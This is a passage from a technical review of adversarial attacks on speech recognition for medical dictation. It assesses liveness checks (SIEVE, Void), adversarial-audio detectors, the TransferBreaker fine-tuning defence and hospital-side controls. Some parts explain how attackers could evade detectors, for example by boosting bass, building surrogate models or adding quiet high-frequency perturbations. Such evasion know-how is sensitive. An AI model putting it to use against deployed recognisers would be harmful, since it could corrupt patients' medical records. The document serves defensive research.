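The 33.5% WER is also hard to reconcile with the design. If the checks had blocked the attacked recordings, there would have been no text, and a transcript with every word missing has a WER of 100%. The lower figure suggests that most of the attacked speech got through, unless Panwar and colleagues counted only the recordings that passed. They give no detection or false-alarm rate that would settle the question.

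Their comparison with other methods doesn't help much either. It lists WERs of 32.6%, 34.6% and 40.5%, so one of the three comparators did better than DeepAdversaryDefense. The reference for the 32.6% is a 2001 survey of approximate string matching, not a speech recogniser, and the reference for the 34.6% is a 2015 paper on coping with background noise. The reference for the 40.5%, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), is at least relevant, but its recognisers were trained on LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, not TIMIT. The references may be misnumbered. As printed, the comparison doesn't show whether DeepAdversaryDefense is better or worse than other methods.

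### Can the printed loss train the network?

Panwar and colleagues say they build the two checks into the network by adding them to its training loss. In simplified notation, the total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta, x, y) + R(x) + \alpha(x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is an adversarial version of the CTC loss, and $R$ and $\alpha$ are the power ratio and the angle. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the total. But $R$ and $\alpha$ depend only on the recording, and changing the network doesn't change the recording. Their gradients with respect to $\theta$ are therefore zero:

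$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The network would learn the same thing without the two extra terms. Even if they could affect it, they would be counterproductive, because reducing $R$ favours sound with less low-frequency power, which is the sign of a loudspeaker, and reducing $\alpha$ favours an angle of zero regardless of where the doctor is sitting.

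A loss that worked would have to connect the checks to the network's output. It could, for instance, penalise the network for producing confident text when a recording fails a check:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}} = (1 - g(x))\; c_\theta(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ is 1 if the recording passes and 0 if it fails, and $c_\theta(x)$ is the network's confidence in its transcript. Panwar and colleagues describe such a penalty in words, but their formulas don't include it. A simpler reading is that the checks act as a fixed gate in front of the recogniser. That could work without training, but it would need thresholds, which the paper doesn't give.

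### The driver's voice

In several places, the DeepAdversaryDefense paper describes its direction check as a way to identify the "driver's voice", which is puzzling in a medical system. The phrase and both formulas match earlier work on cars, which the paper doesn't cite. In *SIEVE*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) wanted a car to obey its driver and ignore passengers, phones and commands hidden in songs on the stereo. The DeepAdversaryDefense paper also describes $\Delta N$ as the length of a segment and $D_0$ as the distance between speakers. The formula only makes sense with the definitions in *SIEVE*, where $\Delta N$ is the delay and $D_0$ is the distance between microphones.

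SIEVE has three stages. The first checks whether the same sound arrives at slightly different times, a sign that several of the car's loudspeakers are playing at once. The second uses the power ratio to tell a person from a single loudspeaker. The third measures the sound's direction with two microphones 5 cm apart, positioned so that the driver's voice reaches both at the same time. To get usable angles from such a small spacing, Wang, Cao and colleagues recorded 96,000 samples per second, six times as many as Whisper uses.

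SIEVE has another test for attackers who boost the low frequencies before playing a command, which makes the power ratio look human. Boosting the spectrum leaves tiny ripples in the waveform, so SIEVE counts the samples that are higher or lower than both their neighbours. These typically made up more than 35% of the samples in boosted recordings and less than 35% in live voices. With that threshold, the test was 99.62% accurate. The power ratio alone identified 99.05% of ordinary replayed voices.

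They tested the system in a Toyota Camry, using the car's loudspeakers and three phones. The table gives the accuracy of the first two stages.

| Decision | Engine idling | Local streets | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loudspeaker or several | 83.3% | 73.8% | 71.4% |
| Person or loudspeaker | 97.46% | 96.75% | 94.20% |

The top row comes from only 42 recordings per condition. On the highway, SIEVE recognised a single loudspeaker as a single source 58.3% of the time. A driver's voice is also a single source, so this stage might reject many genuine commands in noisy places.

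The direction check distinguished the driver from the passengers with 96.76% accuracy over 2,437 short audio segments. It wrongly accepted or rejected a voice in roughly 3% to 4% of cases. These figures are hard to reconcile with how much the measured delays varied. SIEVE accepts a voice as the driver's if the delay is at most two samples, but with the engine idling, the driver's measured delay had a standard deviation of 4.15 samples. Either a few segments gave very inaccurate delays, or the check is less reliable than the overall accuracy suggests.

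A car is also an unusually easy place to use the direction of a sound, because the seats don't move much and only one person is allowed to give orders. Even there, a driver who leaned on the armrest could be mistaken for the passenger behind. Wang, Cao and colleagues therefore also compared the sound of the wake-up phrase with earlier ones. Accuracy fell when the speaker was within about two feet (60 cm) of the microphones, because the formula assumes a distant source. A doctor dictating into a device on the desk may be closer than that.

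SIEVE's tests used replayed speech and real passengers, with no perturbations computed to fool a recogniser. The results are therefore evidence that the system can often tell where a voice comes from, but they don't show how it would respond to an adversarial example.

### Recognising a loudspeaker

Liveness detection, which means deciding whether a sound comes from a living person, has been tested on a much larger scale than SIEVE. *Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) describes a fast version for voice assistants that works with one microphone. In one example, about 70% of the power in a live voice was below 1 kHz, while a phone's loudspeaker spread the same share over frequencies up to about 4 kHz. Good loudspeakers don't spread the power this way, but they produce fewer sharp peaks at low frequencies than a live voice. Void summarises such differences in 97 numbers and gives them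 to a standard classifier.

Ahmed and colleagues recorded 10,209 commands from 120 people and played them through 15 devices, producing 244,964 replayed recordings. They report an equal error rate of 0.3% on their own recordings but 11.6% on the public ASVspoof 2017 collection. This is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts loudspeakers as often as it wrongly rejects people. The ASVspoof collection includes professional audio equipment and was built to test defences for speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person and doesn't transcribe speech.

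The next table shows how the detection rate varied with the attack and the equipment.

| Sound from the loudspeaker | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Commands distorted until people can't understand them | 99.7% |
| Replayed commands while two people chat nearby | 98.2% |
| Replayed commands in a different part of the building | 96.2% |
| Synthetic voice | 90.2% |
| Replayed commands with altered bass and treble | 86.3% to 89.1% |
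| New voices through loudspeakers absent from training | 82.1% |
| Replayed commands through one model of studio monitor | 81.1% |

The distorted commands in the top row sound like noise, unlike a small perturbation hidden in speech or music. In principle this difference shouldn't matter, because Void looks for traces of the loudspeaker, not of the attack. Void can reasonably be expected to catch many of the songs that NI-Occam and ZQ-Attack play, but Ahmed and colleagues tested neither attack. An attacker who can choose a good loudspeaker and adjust the bass has a better chance of evading Void.

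In daily use, false rejections matter more than the detection rate. Ahmed and colleagues consider a setting that rejects up to 5% of live voices. In a survey they cite, most people gave a voice assistant fewer than 20 commands a month, which would mean about one rejection a month. A surgeon who gave 20 commands during an operation would have about one rejected per operation. Ahmed and colleagues suggest asking for a spoken password after a rejection, which may be acceptable at home but would be irritating, or worse, during surgery.

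More microphones may reduce the errors. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the microphones already built into smart speakers and reports 99.84% accuracy on 32,780 recordings with 14 attacking devices. The method needs only the sound the smart speaker collects, so nobody has to wear a sensor. Void's gap between 0.3% and 11.6% is a good reason to wait for tests on other people's recordings before relying on that figure.

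### Detecting adversarial audio after it has crossed a room

SIEVE, Void and the system by Meng and colleagues check whether a sound came from the wrong source. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) presents a way to detect adversarial audio itself, including audio that has passed through a loudspeaker and a microphone. Wang, Lei and colleagues attacked four speaker verification systems with PGD and collected about 630,000 adversarial recordings, totalling 800 hours. They made most of these in a soundproof studio, playing the audio through three loudspeakers and recording it on three phones 30 cm away.

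If a hospital checks a doctor's identity by voice, black-box attackers can target that check too. When perturbations were crafted on three of the systems and the file was fed directly to the fourth, it accepted the wrong person in 66.7% to 88.9% of cases. Playing the audio through the air reduced these rates by 6 to 13 percentage points on average. Wang, Lei and colleagues then trained a network to imitate the effect of loudspeakers and microphones, and optimised the perturbation through it. Success against one system rose from 57.8% to 75.8%.

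Their detector learns only from genuine recordings, so it doesn't need examples of every attack. A network $\phi$ turns each recording into a point in a space with many dimensions, and training looks for a small sphere that contains nearly all the genuine ones:

$$\min_{R,\,c}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; \|\phi(x_i) - c\|^2 - R^2\big)$$

Here $c$ is the centre of the sphere and $R$ is now its radius. The detector flags any recording that falls outside the sphere. When trained on audiobooks with only this loss, it raised false alarms on 8.0% of other audiobook recordings and 65.7% of YouTube recordings. Ordinary variation in microphones and background noise was enough to put a genuine voice outside the sphere.

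The full version compares several layers of a wav2vec 2.0 network and uses genuine recordings from both sources to align them. Its equal error rate was 11.2%, and its false-alarm rate was 2.6% on audiobooks but still 19.9% on YouTube recordings. Hospital audio would be a third kind of recording, so the detector would probably need genuine examples from the wards where it would run.

The detector might also be responding to the replay and not to the perturbation, because about 93% of the adversarial recordings in the collection had been through a loudspeaker and a phone, but the genuine recordings had not. A detector that responds to replay would be useful for checking the source of a sound, but useless against a tampered file that nobody has played aloud. Wang, Lei and colleagues don't report separate detection rates for files. They also tested only attacks on speaker verification, so the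 results may not carry over to perturbations that change words.

### Medical audio beyond the reach of a source check

Voice commands in an operating theatre are the most promising medical use for these checks. The hospital can install the microphones, few people need to give commands, and an attacker would have to play sound in the room. But a surgeon moves around the table, which makes a fixed angle impractical, and music may be playing from a loudspeaker while they speak. Void could still detect a replayed command when people were talking, but its main tests didn't include a live command with music behind it, the case that would cause false rejections.

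An AI scribe has to record the patient, the doctor, and sometimes a relative or an interpreter. They may sit anywhere, so the direction of a sound could at best show which words came from an unexpected part of the room. Some legitimate voices also come from loudspeakers, such as an interpreter on a speakerphone, a patient on a video call or someone who uses a speech-generating device. A system that rejected all sound from loudspeakers would leave their words out of the note.

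On a telephone line, the service receives one channel, so it can't calculate which direction a sound came from. Traditional phone connections also remove most sound below about 300 Hz, the range where live voices and small loudspeakers differ most. A threshold set for a microphone in the room might therefore reject genuine callers, and one set for phone audio would have less information to work with. A malicious caller who speaks live would still pass a check for live speech.

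An uploaded file presents a different problem because the attacker can alter it after it is recorded. A check during recording might correctly confirm that the doctor was speaking live, but it wouldn't cover later changes. If the hospital instead checks the file on arrival, the file still contains the doctor's real voice, with its normal spectrum. When the recording has two channels, the attacker can preserve the delay between them by adding the same perturbation to both with a matching delay.

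The power ratio $R$ is unlikely to reveal a quiet perturbation. Suppose 99.5% of the power in a doctor's recording lies between 85 Hz and 2 kHz, as it did for most of the live voices in SIEVE's tests. An attacker adds a perturbation 27 dB below the speech, the level in Nafez and colleagues' attack, and puts all of it above 2 kHz. The perturbation has about 0.2% of the speech's power, so if it is uncorrelated with the speech, $R$ falls from 0.995 to 0.993, which is still above SIEVE's threshold of 0.96.

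The same weakness could affect live speech. If a phone on the desk plays a faint universal perturbation while the doctor talks, the strongest match between the two microphones will probably still be the doctor's voice, so the system will report the doctor's direction. Noise as loud as Reif and colleagues' bursts might shift the measured angle or the spectrum enough for the check to detect it. A quieter perturbation would be more likely to pass the check, but it would still have to work after crossing the room.

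## Can a recogniser be trained to resist attacks made on its public base model?

A tampered dictation file can pass every check on who was speaking, so the recogniser itself has to transcribe the speech correctly despite the perturbation. Training it to do this requires the ability to change its parameters, which vendors and hospitals that run their own recogniser have, but a vendor's customers don't.

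Nafez and colleagues propose TransferBreaker, a defence for private models fine-tuned from a public one. It cut the average word error rate (WER) under attack from 92.6% to 27.8% when the attacker had the public model but did not try to imitate the defence. Against an attacker who did try, the WER was between 37% and 49%.

### Standard adversarial fine-tuning

In adversarial fine-tuning, the training software attacks the model as it learns and trains it to transcribe the attacked recordings correctly. In an early example, *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020), the recogniser's WER under attack was up to 90% before this training and 55% afterwards. Its WER on clean speech also fell by 1.8 points from 18.3%, perhaps because the altered recordings served as extra training data for a fairly weak model. More accurate recognisers usually lose some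 accuracy on clean speech when trained this way.

With $\theta_t$ for the private model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}_t$ for its loss, the standard method solves

$$\min_{\theta_t}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}_t(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the perturbation that most increases the loss on a given recording, as an attacker would. The defender then chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training recordings $x$ and their transcripts $y$. The model changes after every training step, so the software has to keep computing new perturbations.

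If the perturbation is small and the limit applies to each sample separately, the inner maximum is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}_t(x,y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_t(x,y)\|_1$$

where the last term adds up the sizes of the gradient at every sample, ignoring the signs. Training therefore tries to make the model less sensitive to every possible small change in the sound. An attacker who can't see the private model can't compute its gradient, and may never find most of the changes that would hurt it. Nafez and colleagues argue that standard training wastes effort on these and constrains the model more than necessary.

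Standard training left the Polish version of Whisper medium with a word error rate of 44.0% on adversarial audio crafted using the public model. Training for eight passes through the data instead of four lowered this only to 41.5%.

### Training against the public model's weaknesses

The first part of TransferBreaker makes the perturbations on the public base model, which stays frozen, and trains the private model to transcribe the results:

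$$\delta_{\text{base}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}_b(x+\delta,\,y), \qquad \min_{\theta_t}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}_t(x+\delta_{\text{base}},\,y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_b$ is the base model's loss. The defender solves the same problem as the attacker, on the same public base model. As in any transfer attack, the damage from a small perturbation depends on how closely the base and private models' gradients align, so training only has to make the private model less sensitive to perturbations that raise the base model's loss.

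A made-up example with three samples shows the benefit and the risk of training against base perturbations. Suppose the private model's gradient is (3, −2, 1) and the base model's gradient is positive at all three samples. The standard penalty adds the absolute values, giving 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, while the penalty from base perturbations keeps the signs, giving 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. If training changes the private gradient to (3, −4, 1), the base penalty falls to zero and perturbations from the public model become harmless. But the standard penalty rises to 8, so the model is more sensitive overall, which an attacker with a better surrogate could exploit.

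The training perturbations have about three times the power of those in the tests, with an SNR of 22 dB instead of 27 dB. They can be louder because nobody has to listen to the training audio, and the extra power makes up for a weaker attack, which uses only ten gradient steps compared with 50 in the tests.

On Polish Whisper medium, this part alone lowered the WER under attack to 22.4%, half the figure for standard training. It also reduced accuracy on clean speech less, with a WER of 11.0% instead of 12.9%.

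### Mixing gradients from both models

An attacker who knows about the defence can apply it to their own copy of the public model and use the result as a surrogate. Because the surrogate no longer has the base model's weaknesses, attacks made on it must exploit other weaknesses, which the private model may share.

TransferBreaker's second kind of perturbation is meant to cover these shared weaknesses. It uses gradients from both models. At step $j$ of $n$, the direction is

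$$g_j = (1-w_j)\,\frac{g_b}{\|g_b\|_1} + w_j\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1}, \qquad w_j = \frac{j}{2n}$$

where $g_b$ and $g_t$ are the gradients of the base and private models. Dividing each by its total size keeps one from swamping the other. With ten steps, the private model's share grows from 5% at the first step to 50% at the last. The perturbation starts out as an attack on the public model and gradually adapts to the private one.

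Reversing the schedule made little difference in a test on Polish Whisper medium. The WER against an attacker with a surrogate was 44.1% with this schedule and 44.8% with the reverse, which starts with equal shares and ends close to the base model. Equal shares throughout gave 49.0%.

### Keeping the encoder's output steady

The third part acts on the vectors that the encoder produces. Nafez and colleagues noticed that the perturbations which caused the most errors also tended to move these vectors the furthest. They therefore added a penalty:

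$$\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\big\|_2^2$$

$h_t(x+\delta)$ is the private model's representation of the attacked recording, $h_b(x)$ is the base model's representation of the clean one, and $d$ is the number of values compared. The private model is pulled towards the same base model the attacker is using, but only towards its representation of clean speech, which is good. Only the base model's response to attacked speech is dangerous.

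The difference inside the penalty has two components:

$$h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x) = \big[h_t(x+\delta) - h_t(x)\big] + \big[h_t(x) - h_b(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the shift that the attack causes, and the second is the drift that fine-tuning causes. Penalising the first alone also helped, but less than penalising both. On Polish Whisper medium, the WER under attack was 28.4% without a penalty, 26.6% when the reference was the private model's own clean representation, and 24.2% when it was the base model's. A frozen reference also prevents the encoder from satisfying the penalty by producing the same output for every recording.

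Penalising drift could be a drawback for a medical vendor, which fine-tunes a model in order to change it. The penalty had little effect on clean accuracy in these tests, but the tests used only about 30 hours of everyday sentences per language. Fine-tuning on thousands of hours of clinical speech might require the encoder to move much further from its starting point.

The complete training loss is

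$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}\big(f_t(x),y\big) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_t(x+\delta),y\big) + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{d}\big\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The first term rewards correct transcripts of clean speech, the second rewards correct transcripts of attacked speech, and the third is the penalty. The weights are $\lambda_1 = 4$ and $\lambda_2 = 2.5$. For each $\delta$, the software randomly chooses a base perturbation or a mixed one with equal probability. Using both every time lowered the WER under attack by only 0.4 points and increased the training time from 20.8 to 40.5 hours.

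### Results against the public model

The table averages results across four models (two versions of Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B) and three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic). The attacker crafts the adversarial audio using the public model.

| Training | WER, clean | WER, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3% | 42.8% |
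| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

With TransferBreaker, the attack raised the WER about nine points above its level on clean speech, compared with 76 points after ordinary fine-tuning. The WER under attack ranged from 17.2% for MMS-1B in Polish to 38.9% for the same model in Arabic, where the WER on clean speech was already 28.5%. In Finnish, even with only about two and a half hours of training speech, the method lowered the WER under attack from 96.3% to 26.0%.

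A determined attacker would probably do slightly better than the 27.8% in the table. Nafez and colleagues tried seven other attacks on six of the defended models, and on every model at least one of them beat the attack used for that figure, by 1.4 to 3.6 points. The largest gap came from plain PGD with 1,000 steps. These differences are small compared with the drop from 92.6%.

The defence raises WER on clean speech by 2.5 points, or one extra error in every 40 words. Judged on accuracy alone, it would be worth using only if about 4% or more of all recordings were hostile, a slightly lower threshold than for the CleanUNet denoiser. A hospital should expect far fewer hostile recordings than that, so the reason to use the defence would have to be that it prevents rare disasters or has benefits for ordinary audio.

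There is some evidence of such benefits. Nafez and colleagues added background chatter to the Polish test recordings at an SNR of 15 dB, and separately compressed the recordings with AMR-NB, a codec for mobile phone calls. The table gives the WER with ordinary fine-tuning and with TransferBreaker.

| Model | Clean | Background chatter | Phone compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 9.6% → 12.0% | 12.9% → 13.2% | 17.8% → 15.6% |
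| wav2vec 2.0 | 12.2% → 16.8% | 22.6% → 20.7% | 29.1% → 25.1% |
| MMS-1B | 8.9% → 10.7% | 15.6% → 14.1% | 20.1% → 17.2% |

On compressed speech, all three defended models made fewer errors than the undefended ones. This training might therefore help an automated telephone line even if nobody attacks it, but it would probably make transcripts slightly worse for a clinician dictating in a quiet office.

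TransferBreaker makes training much slower but does not slow transcription. One pass through 30 hours of Polish speech on a consumer graphics card took 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning of Whisper medium, 2.91 with standard adversarial fine-tuning and 5.20 with TransferBreaker. Nabla says it used 7,000 hours of medical audio. If training time grows in proportion to the data, four passes through that much audio with TransferBreaker would take about 200 days on one such card. A company with a few dozen data-centre cards could manage that, but repeating it for every update would be expensive.

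### An attacker who copies the defence

Nafez and colleagues have published their code, so a defender should assume that attackers can use it. In the harder test, the attacker applies TransferBreaker to the public model using their own data, a collection of audiobooks, and then crafts the adversarial audio on the resulting model. The attacker still never queries the private model or sees its training data.

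The next table averages Whisper medium, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B over Polish and Portuguese, and also shows what each part of the method contributes.

| Training | Clean | Attack from public model | Attack from surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.9% | 91.4% | – |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Base perturbations | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| Base perturbations and penalty | 15.2% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
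| Base and standard perturbations | 16.5% | 28.9% | 45.2% |
| Base and mixed perturbations | 15.9% | 26.6% | 44.5% |
| All of TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Base perturbations provide most of the protection against an attacker who uses the public model unchanged. The version that does best against this attacker leaves out mixed perturbations. But it gets more than half the words wrong against attacks made on the surrogate, much as the three-sample example would suggest.

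Adding mixed perturbations lowers the WER against the surrogate by about 12 points but raises it by three or four points against the public model. The penalty reverses most of that increase. Standard perturbations, made on the private model alone, protect almost as well against the surrogate as mixed ones. Most of the improvement seems to come from using the private model's gradients, while the mixing mainly preserves accuracy in the easier test.

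TransferBreaker's advantage over standard adversarial fine-tuning is only 1.9 points against attacks made on the surrogate. Nafez and colleagues didn't repeat the training to measure random variation, so this difference may not be reliable. Against attacks made on the public model, the advantage is 13.6 points and holds for all six combinations of model and language.

Building the surrogate also takes little computation. Training Whisper medium this way on 30 hours of speech takes less than a day on one consumer graphics card, and the attacker needs to do it only once for each base model and language. A more elaborate attack, which looks for weaknesses shared by six versions of the surrogate saved during training, raised the WER in Polish by about two more points but took about 12 times as much computation.

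There is no sign that TransferBreaker seems strong merely because its gradients are hard to compute, which was the problem with neural codecs. When a defence only hides its gradients, white-box attacks often do less damage than transferred ones. Here, attacks that used the private model's own gradients did the most damage, followed by attacks from the surrogate and then attacks from the public model. Under attacks with full access to the private model, the WER was between 54% and 62% for both TransferBreaker and standard training, so neither would protect a vendor whose parameters leaked.

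### Hardening a base model once

TransferBreaker requires each organisation to do its own adversarial training. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) try to harden a base model once, before anyone knows what it will be used for. "Transferable" here means that the protection carries over to new tasks. Three of the researchers also worked on TransferBreaker.

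In their set-up, the base model stays frozen after hardening, and each task learns only a weighted average of the outputs of its layers and a simple classifier on top. A future task might rely on any layer, so the training tries to keep all of them steady:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_\delta\, \mathrm{LSE}_\beta(d_1,\dots,d_L) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}(x)\Big]$$

$d_\ell$ measures how far the attack moves the output of layer $\ell$. $\mathrm{LSE}_\beta$ is a smooth version of the maximum, which concentrates the training on the layers whose outputs move most. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}$ measures how much the hardened model's output for clean speech differs from the original model's. None of this needs transcripts, and the team used 100 hours of unlabelled speech.

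A second stage adjusts each task's classifier. The classifier's answer can't change if

$$\|r\|_2 < m$$

where $r$ is the shift in the averaged representation and $m$ is the distance to the nearest boundary between two answers. The first stage makes $r$ smaller, and the second makes $m$ larger, using only clean recordings.

Mousavi and colleagues tested three base models with white-box attacks at 30 dB that took the defence into account. A recording counted as correct only if the model withstood all four attacks they tried. These are the results for wav2vec 2.0:

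| Task | Accuracy under attack, original model | After stage one | After both stages | Full adversarial training for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting single command words | 5.5% | 62.2% | 67.4% | 82.9% |
| Recognising the intent of a command | 2.7% | 61.0% | 66.7% | 77.5% |
| Identifying the speaker | 0.5% | 34.8% | 37.7% | 53.0% |
| Recognising emotion | 0.8% | 26.5% | 29.6% | 38.7% |

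Across all three models, the two stages together reduced accuracy on clean speech by 3.2 points. Hardening took 18.9 hours on one graphics card, plus 0.37 hours for each task. Full adversarial training took 10.7 hours per task, so hardening takes less total time when there are two or more tasks.

Stabilising only the last layer raised accuracy under attack by 22.6 points on wav2vec 2.0, about half the 43.8-point gain from the first stage. TransferBreaker's penalty also covers only the encoder's final output, but it may not need to cover more, because Whisper's decoder uses only the final layer, whereas Mousavi and colleagues' classifiers use every layer. Their test without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}$ is more relevant to TransferBreaker. Without that term, the attack moved the representation 93% less than in the original model, but clean accuracy fell by 20.8 points and accuracy under attack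 rose by only 13.5. A representation can be very stable because it has lost the information the task needs, so TransferBreaker's clean reference probably matters as much as the stability it enforces.

None of the four tasks is transcription. The first two resemble voice control in an operating theatre, where a system chooses from a fixed set of commands. Under attack, the protected model would still get about one in three of those commands wrong. A transcript requires a correct choice for every token, so these accuracies can't be converted into a WER. Wang, Wu and Liu have developed attention-consistency training, a form of adversarial fine-tuning, for speech recognition. Mousavi and colleagues cite it as an example of a defence that protects one task at a time.

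### Conditions outside the tests

Both studies used general speech, and the transcription recordings were mostly of volunteers reading short sentences aloud. Medical speech could be harder to protect, because adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to small changes in sound, and only such changes distinguish "hydralazine" from "hydroxyzine". If the defended model confused such names more often, on clean or attacked recordings, the average WER would barely change, so a vendor would have to count errors in drug names, doses and negations separately.

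Nafez and colleagues also didn't test targeted attacks. They point out that a strong enough guarantee against untargeted attacks would rule out targeted ones too, because an attacker couldn't change the transcript at all. But they offer no such guarantee, and a model that gets a quarter of its words wrong under attack is far from having one. An attacker who wants to change a single dose needs only one particular error. Transfer attacks rarely produce a long sentence word for word, but we can't infer much from that about how hard it would be to change one word.

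Nafez and colleagues did not play their perturbations through a loudspeaker. A room would distort the sound, which should help the defender, but over-the-air attackers usually compensate with more volume. The loudest perturbations in the Nafez tests had an SNR of 17 dB. ZQ-Attack and NI-Occam used louder ones over a loudspeaker, with SNRs of 15.77 dB and 9.65 dB.

TransferBreaker also does not address query-based attacks, because it assumes that the attacker never queries the private model. Someone with a customer account could start with adversarial audio made on a surrogate model and refine it using the vendor's transcripts. The white-box results suggest that the private model still has many weaknesses such an attacker could find.

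The most serious problem may be attacks that change the audio in ways the training never included. Liao and colleagues tested their resynthesised voice on four versions of Whisper small that had been given other forms of adversarial training. These models had a WER of 8% to 10% under ordinary PGD, but 67% to 71% with the resynthesised voice, almost as high as the undefended model's 75%. They did not test TransferBreaker, but it too trains only on small additions to the waveform.

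## What can a hospital test and control when a vendor runs the recogniser?

A hospital that buys transcription as a service can't retrain the model or look inside it, and the vendor may replace it without notice. But the hospital controls how staff record and store audio before the vendor receives it, and what happens to the text that comes back. It can also test the service from outside.

A hospital has a legal reason to test and control what it can when a vendor runs the recogniser. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that liability for a claim may fall on the NHS organisation if the supplier doesn't fully accept it or lacks the cover for it, because the organisation can't delegate its duty of care to the patient.

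### What each side controls

| | Vendor | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Train it to resist attacks; run white-box tests | Ask for test results and the name of the base model |
| Incoming audio | Clean it; run detectors that need probabilities | Control microphones; sign recordings; limit who can upload |
| Queries | Hide scores; look for near-identical recordings across all accounts | Watch its own account |
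| Text | Flag doubtful passages | Compare it with a second recogniser's; require confirmation of critical items; review notes |
| After an incident | Find out which model version ran | Keep the audio; trace the affected notes |

For stored dictation, the most useful protection doesn't analyse the sound at all. The recording device can attach a digital signature to each file:

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(H(x)\big)$$

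Here $x$ is the recording, $H$ is a hash function that turns the file into a short fingerprint, and $k$ is a secret key. Changing a single sample changes the fingerprint, so the signature no longer matches. The signature check catches a perturbation 27 dB below the speech as reliably as a completely resynthesised voice, and it raises no false alarms as long as no legitimate software alters the file after signing. The device therefore has to compress the audio before signing it. The vendor should check the signature immediately before recognition, since a check at the hospital would miss changes made later.

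A signature can't help if the attacker plays sound in the room, controls the recording device or has the key. Encrypting the upload protects a file only in transit. Someone may have altered the file before then, so encryption can't replace a signature. Sending recordings immediately gives an attacker less time to alter them, but the resynthesis attack on Whisper took only about ten seconds per recording.

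A hospital can check the vendor's transcript by running a second recogniser on the same audio and comparing the numbers, drug names and negations. This works best if the two models don't descend from the same base model. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, similarly propose using disagreement between medical AI models as an alarm. However, they address corrupted training data rather than altered audio, and they describe their configurations as unvalidated.

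Asking a person to confirm critical items depends less on the models. After a doctor dictates a prescription, the software can show the drug and dose separately and wait for a click. A spoken "yes" is a weaker check because it goes through the same microphone and recogniser as the original words. In an operating theatre, staff could confirm a command with a foot pedal instead. Confirmation works best immediately after dictation, while the doctor still remembers the intended dose.

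A hospital that keeps the audio can check a transcript against what was actually said. Listeners usually hear the original words in an adversarial recording, so this check can work even if no software detects the perturbation. Khozam, a chief pharmacy information officer in the NHS, suggests in *We can fix the hidden flaws in ambient voice technology* that every AI-written entry be labelled with the tool that generated it, the time and the source material. She was writing about malicious text hidden in patient records, but the same labels would help a hospital find every note that came from a tampered recording.

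Stored consultations are also a privacy risk, and a hospital would need a lawful basis for keeping them and a retention period. Abtahi and colleagues argue that US and European privacy rules can hinder the comparisons across patients and institutions that would reveal an attack.

Random audits are useful for measuring ordinary errors but unlikely to find a rare attack. If one of a day's 10,000 recordings is hostile and staff listen to 50 chosen at random, they have a 0.5% chance of hearing it.

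Mercolli and colleagues recommend deciding where to put these controls with a method from radiation oncology, which also relies on complicated machines. Staff map the whole process and ask what could fail at each step and how that would affect the patient. They also work backwards from a bad outcome, such as a wrong dose in a signed letter, to its possible causes. For dictation, this would draw attention to folders, user accounts and hurried signatures as well as the recogniser.

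### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a hospital transcribes 10,000 recordings a day, one of which is adversarial. A detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary recordings. If $p$ is the share of recordings that are hostile, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

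With $p = 0.0001$, $d = 0.99$ and $f = 0.01$, just under 1% of alarms are true. The detector raises about 100 false alarms for each true one because ordinary recordings far outnumber adversarial ones.

The next table shows how adding a second check and screening only high-risk recordings would change this. The second check has the same error rates as the detector and runs only on the recordings it flagged. The last two rows assume that 500 recordings a day lead to a risky action, such as changing a prescription, and that the attacked recording is one of them.

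| Check | False alarms a day | Chance of catching the attack | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, all recordings | 100 | 99% | 101 |
| Detector and independent second check | 1 | 98% | 1 |
| Detector and second check that repeats 30% of its false alarms | 30 | 98% | 31 |
| One detector, 500 high-risk recordings | 5 | 99% | 5 |
| Detector and independent second check, 500 high-risk recordings | 0.05 | 98% | 0.05 |

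The third row is probably more realistic than the second. Background noise or a strong accent can cause several detectors to flag the same harmless recording, so their false alarms will often coincide. Asking the doctor to confirm the words is closer to an independent check, because the doctor doesn't depend on the sound.

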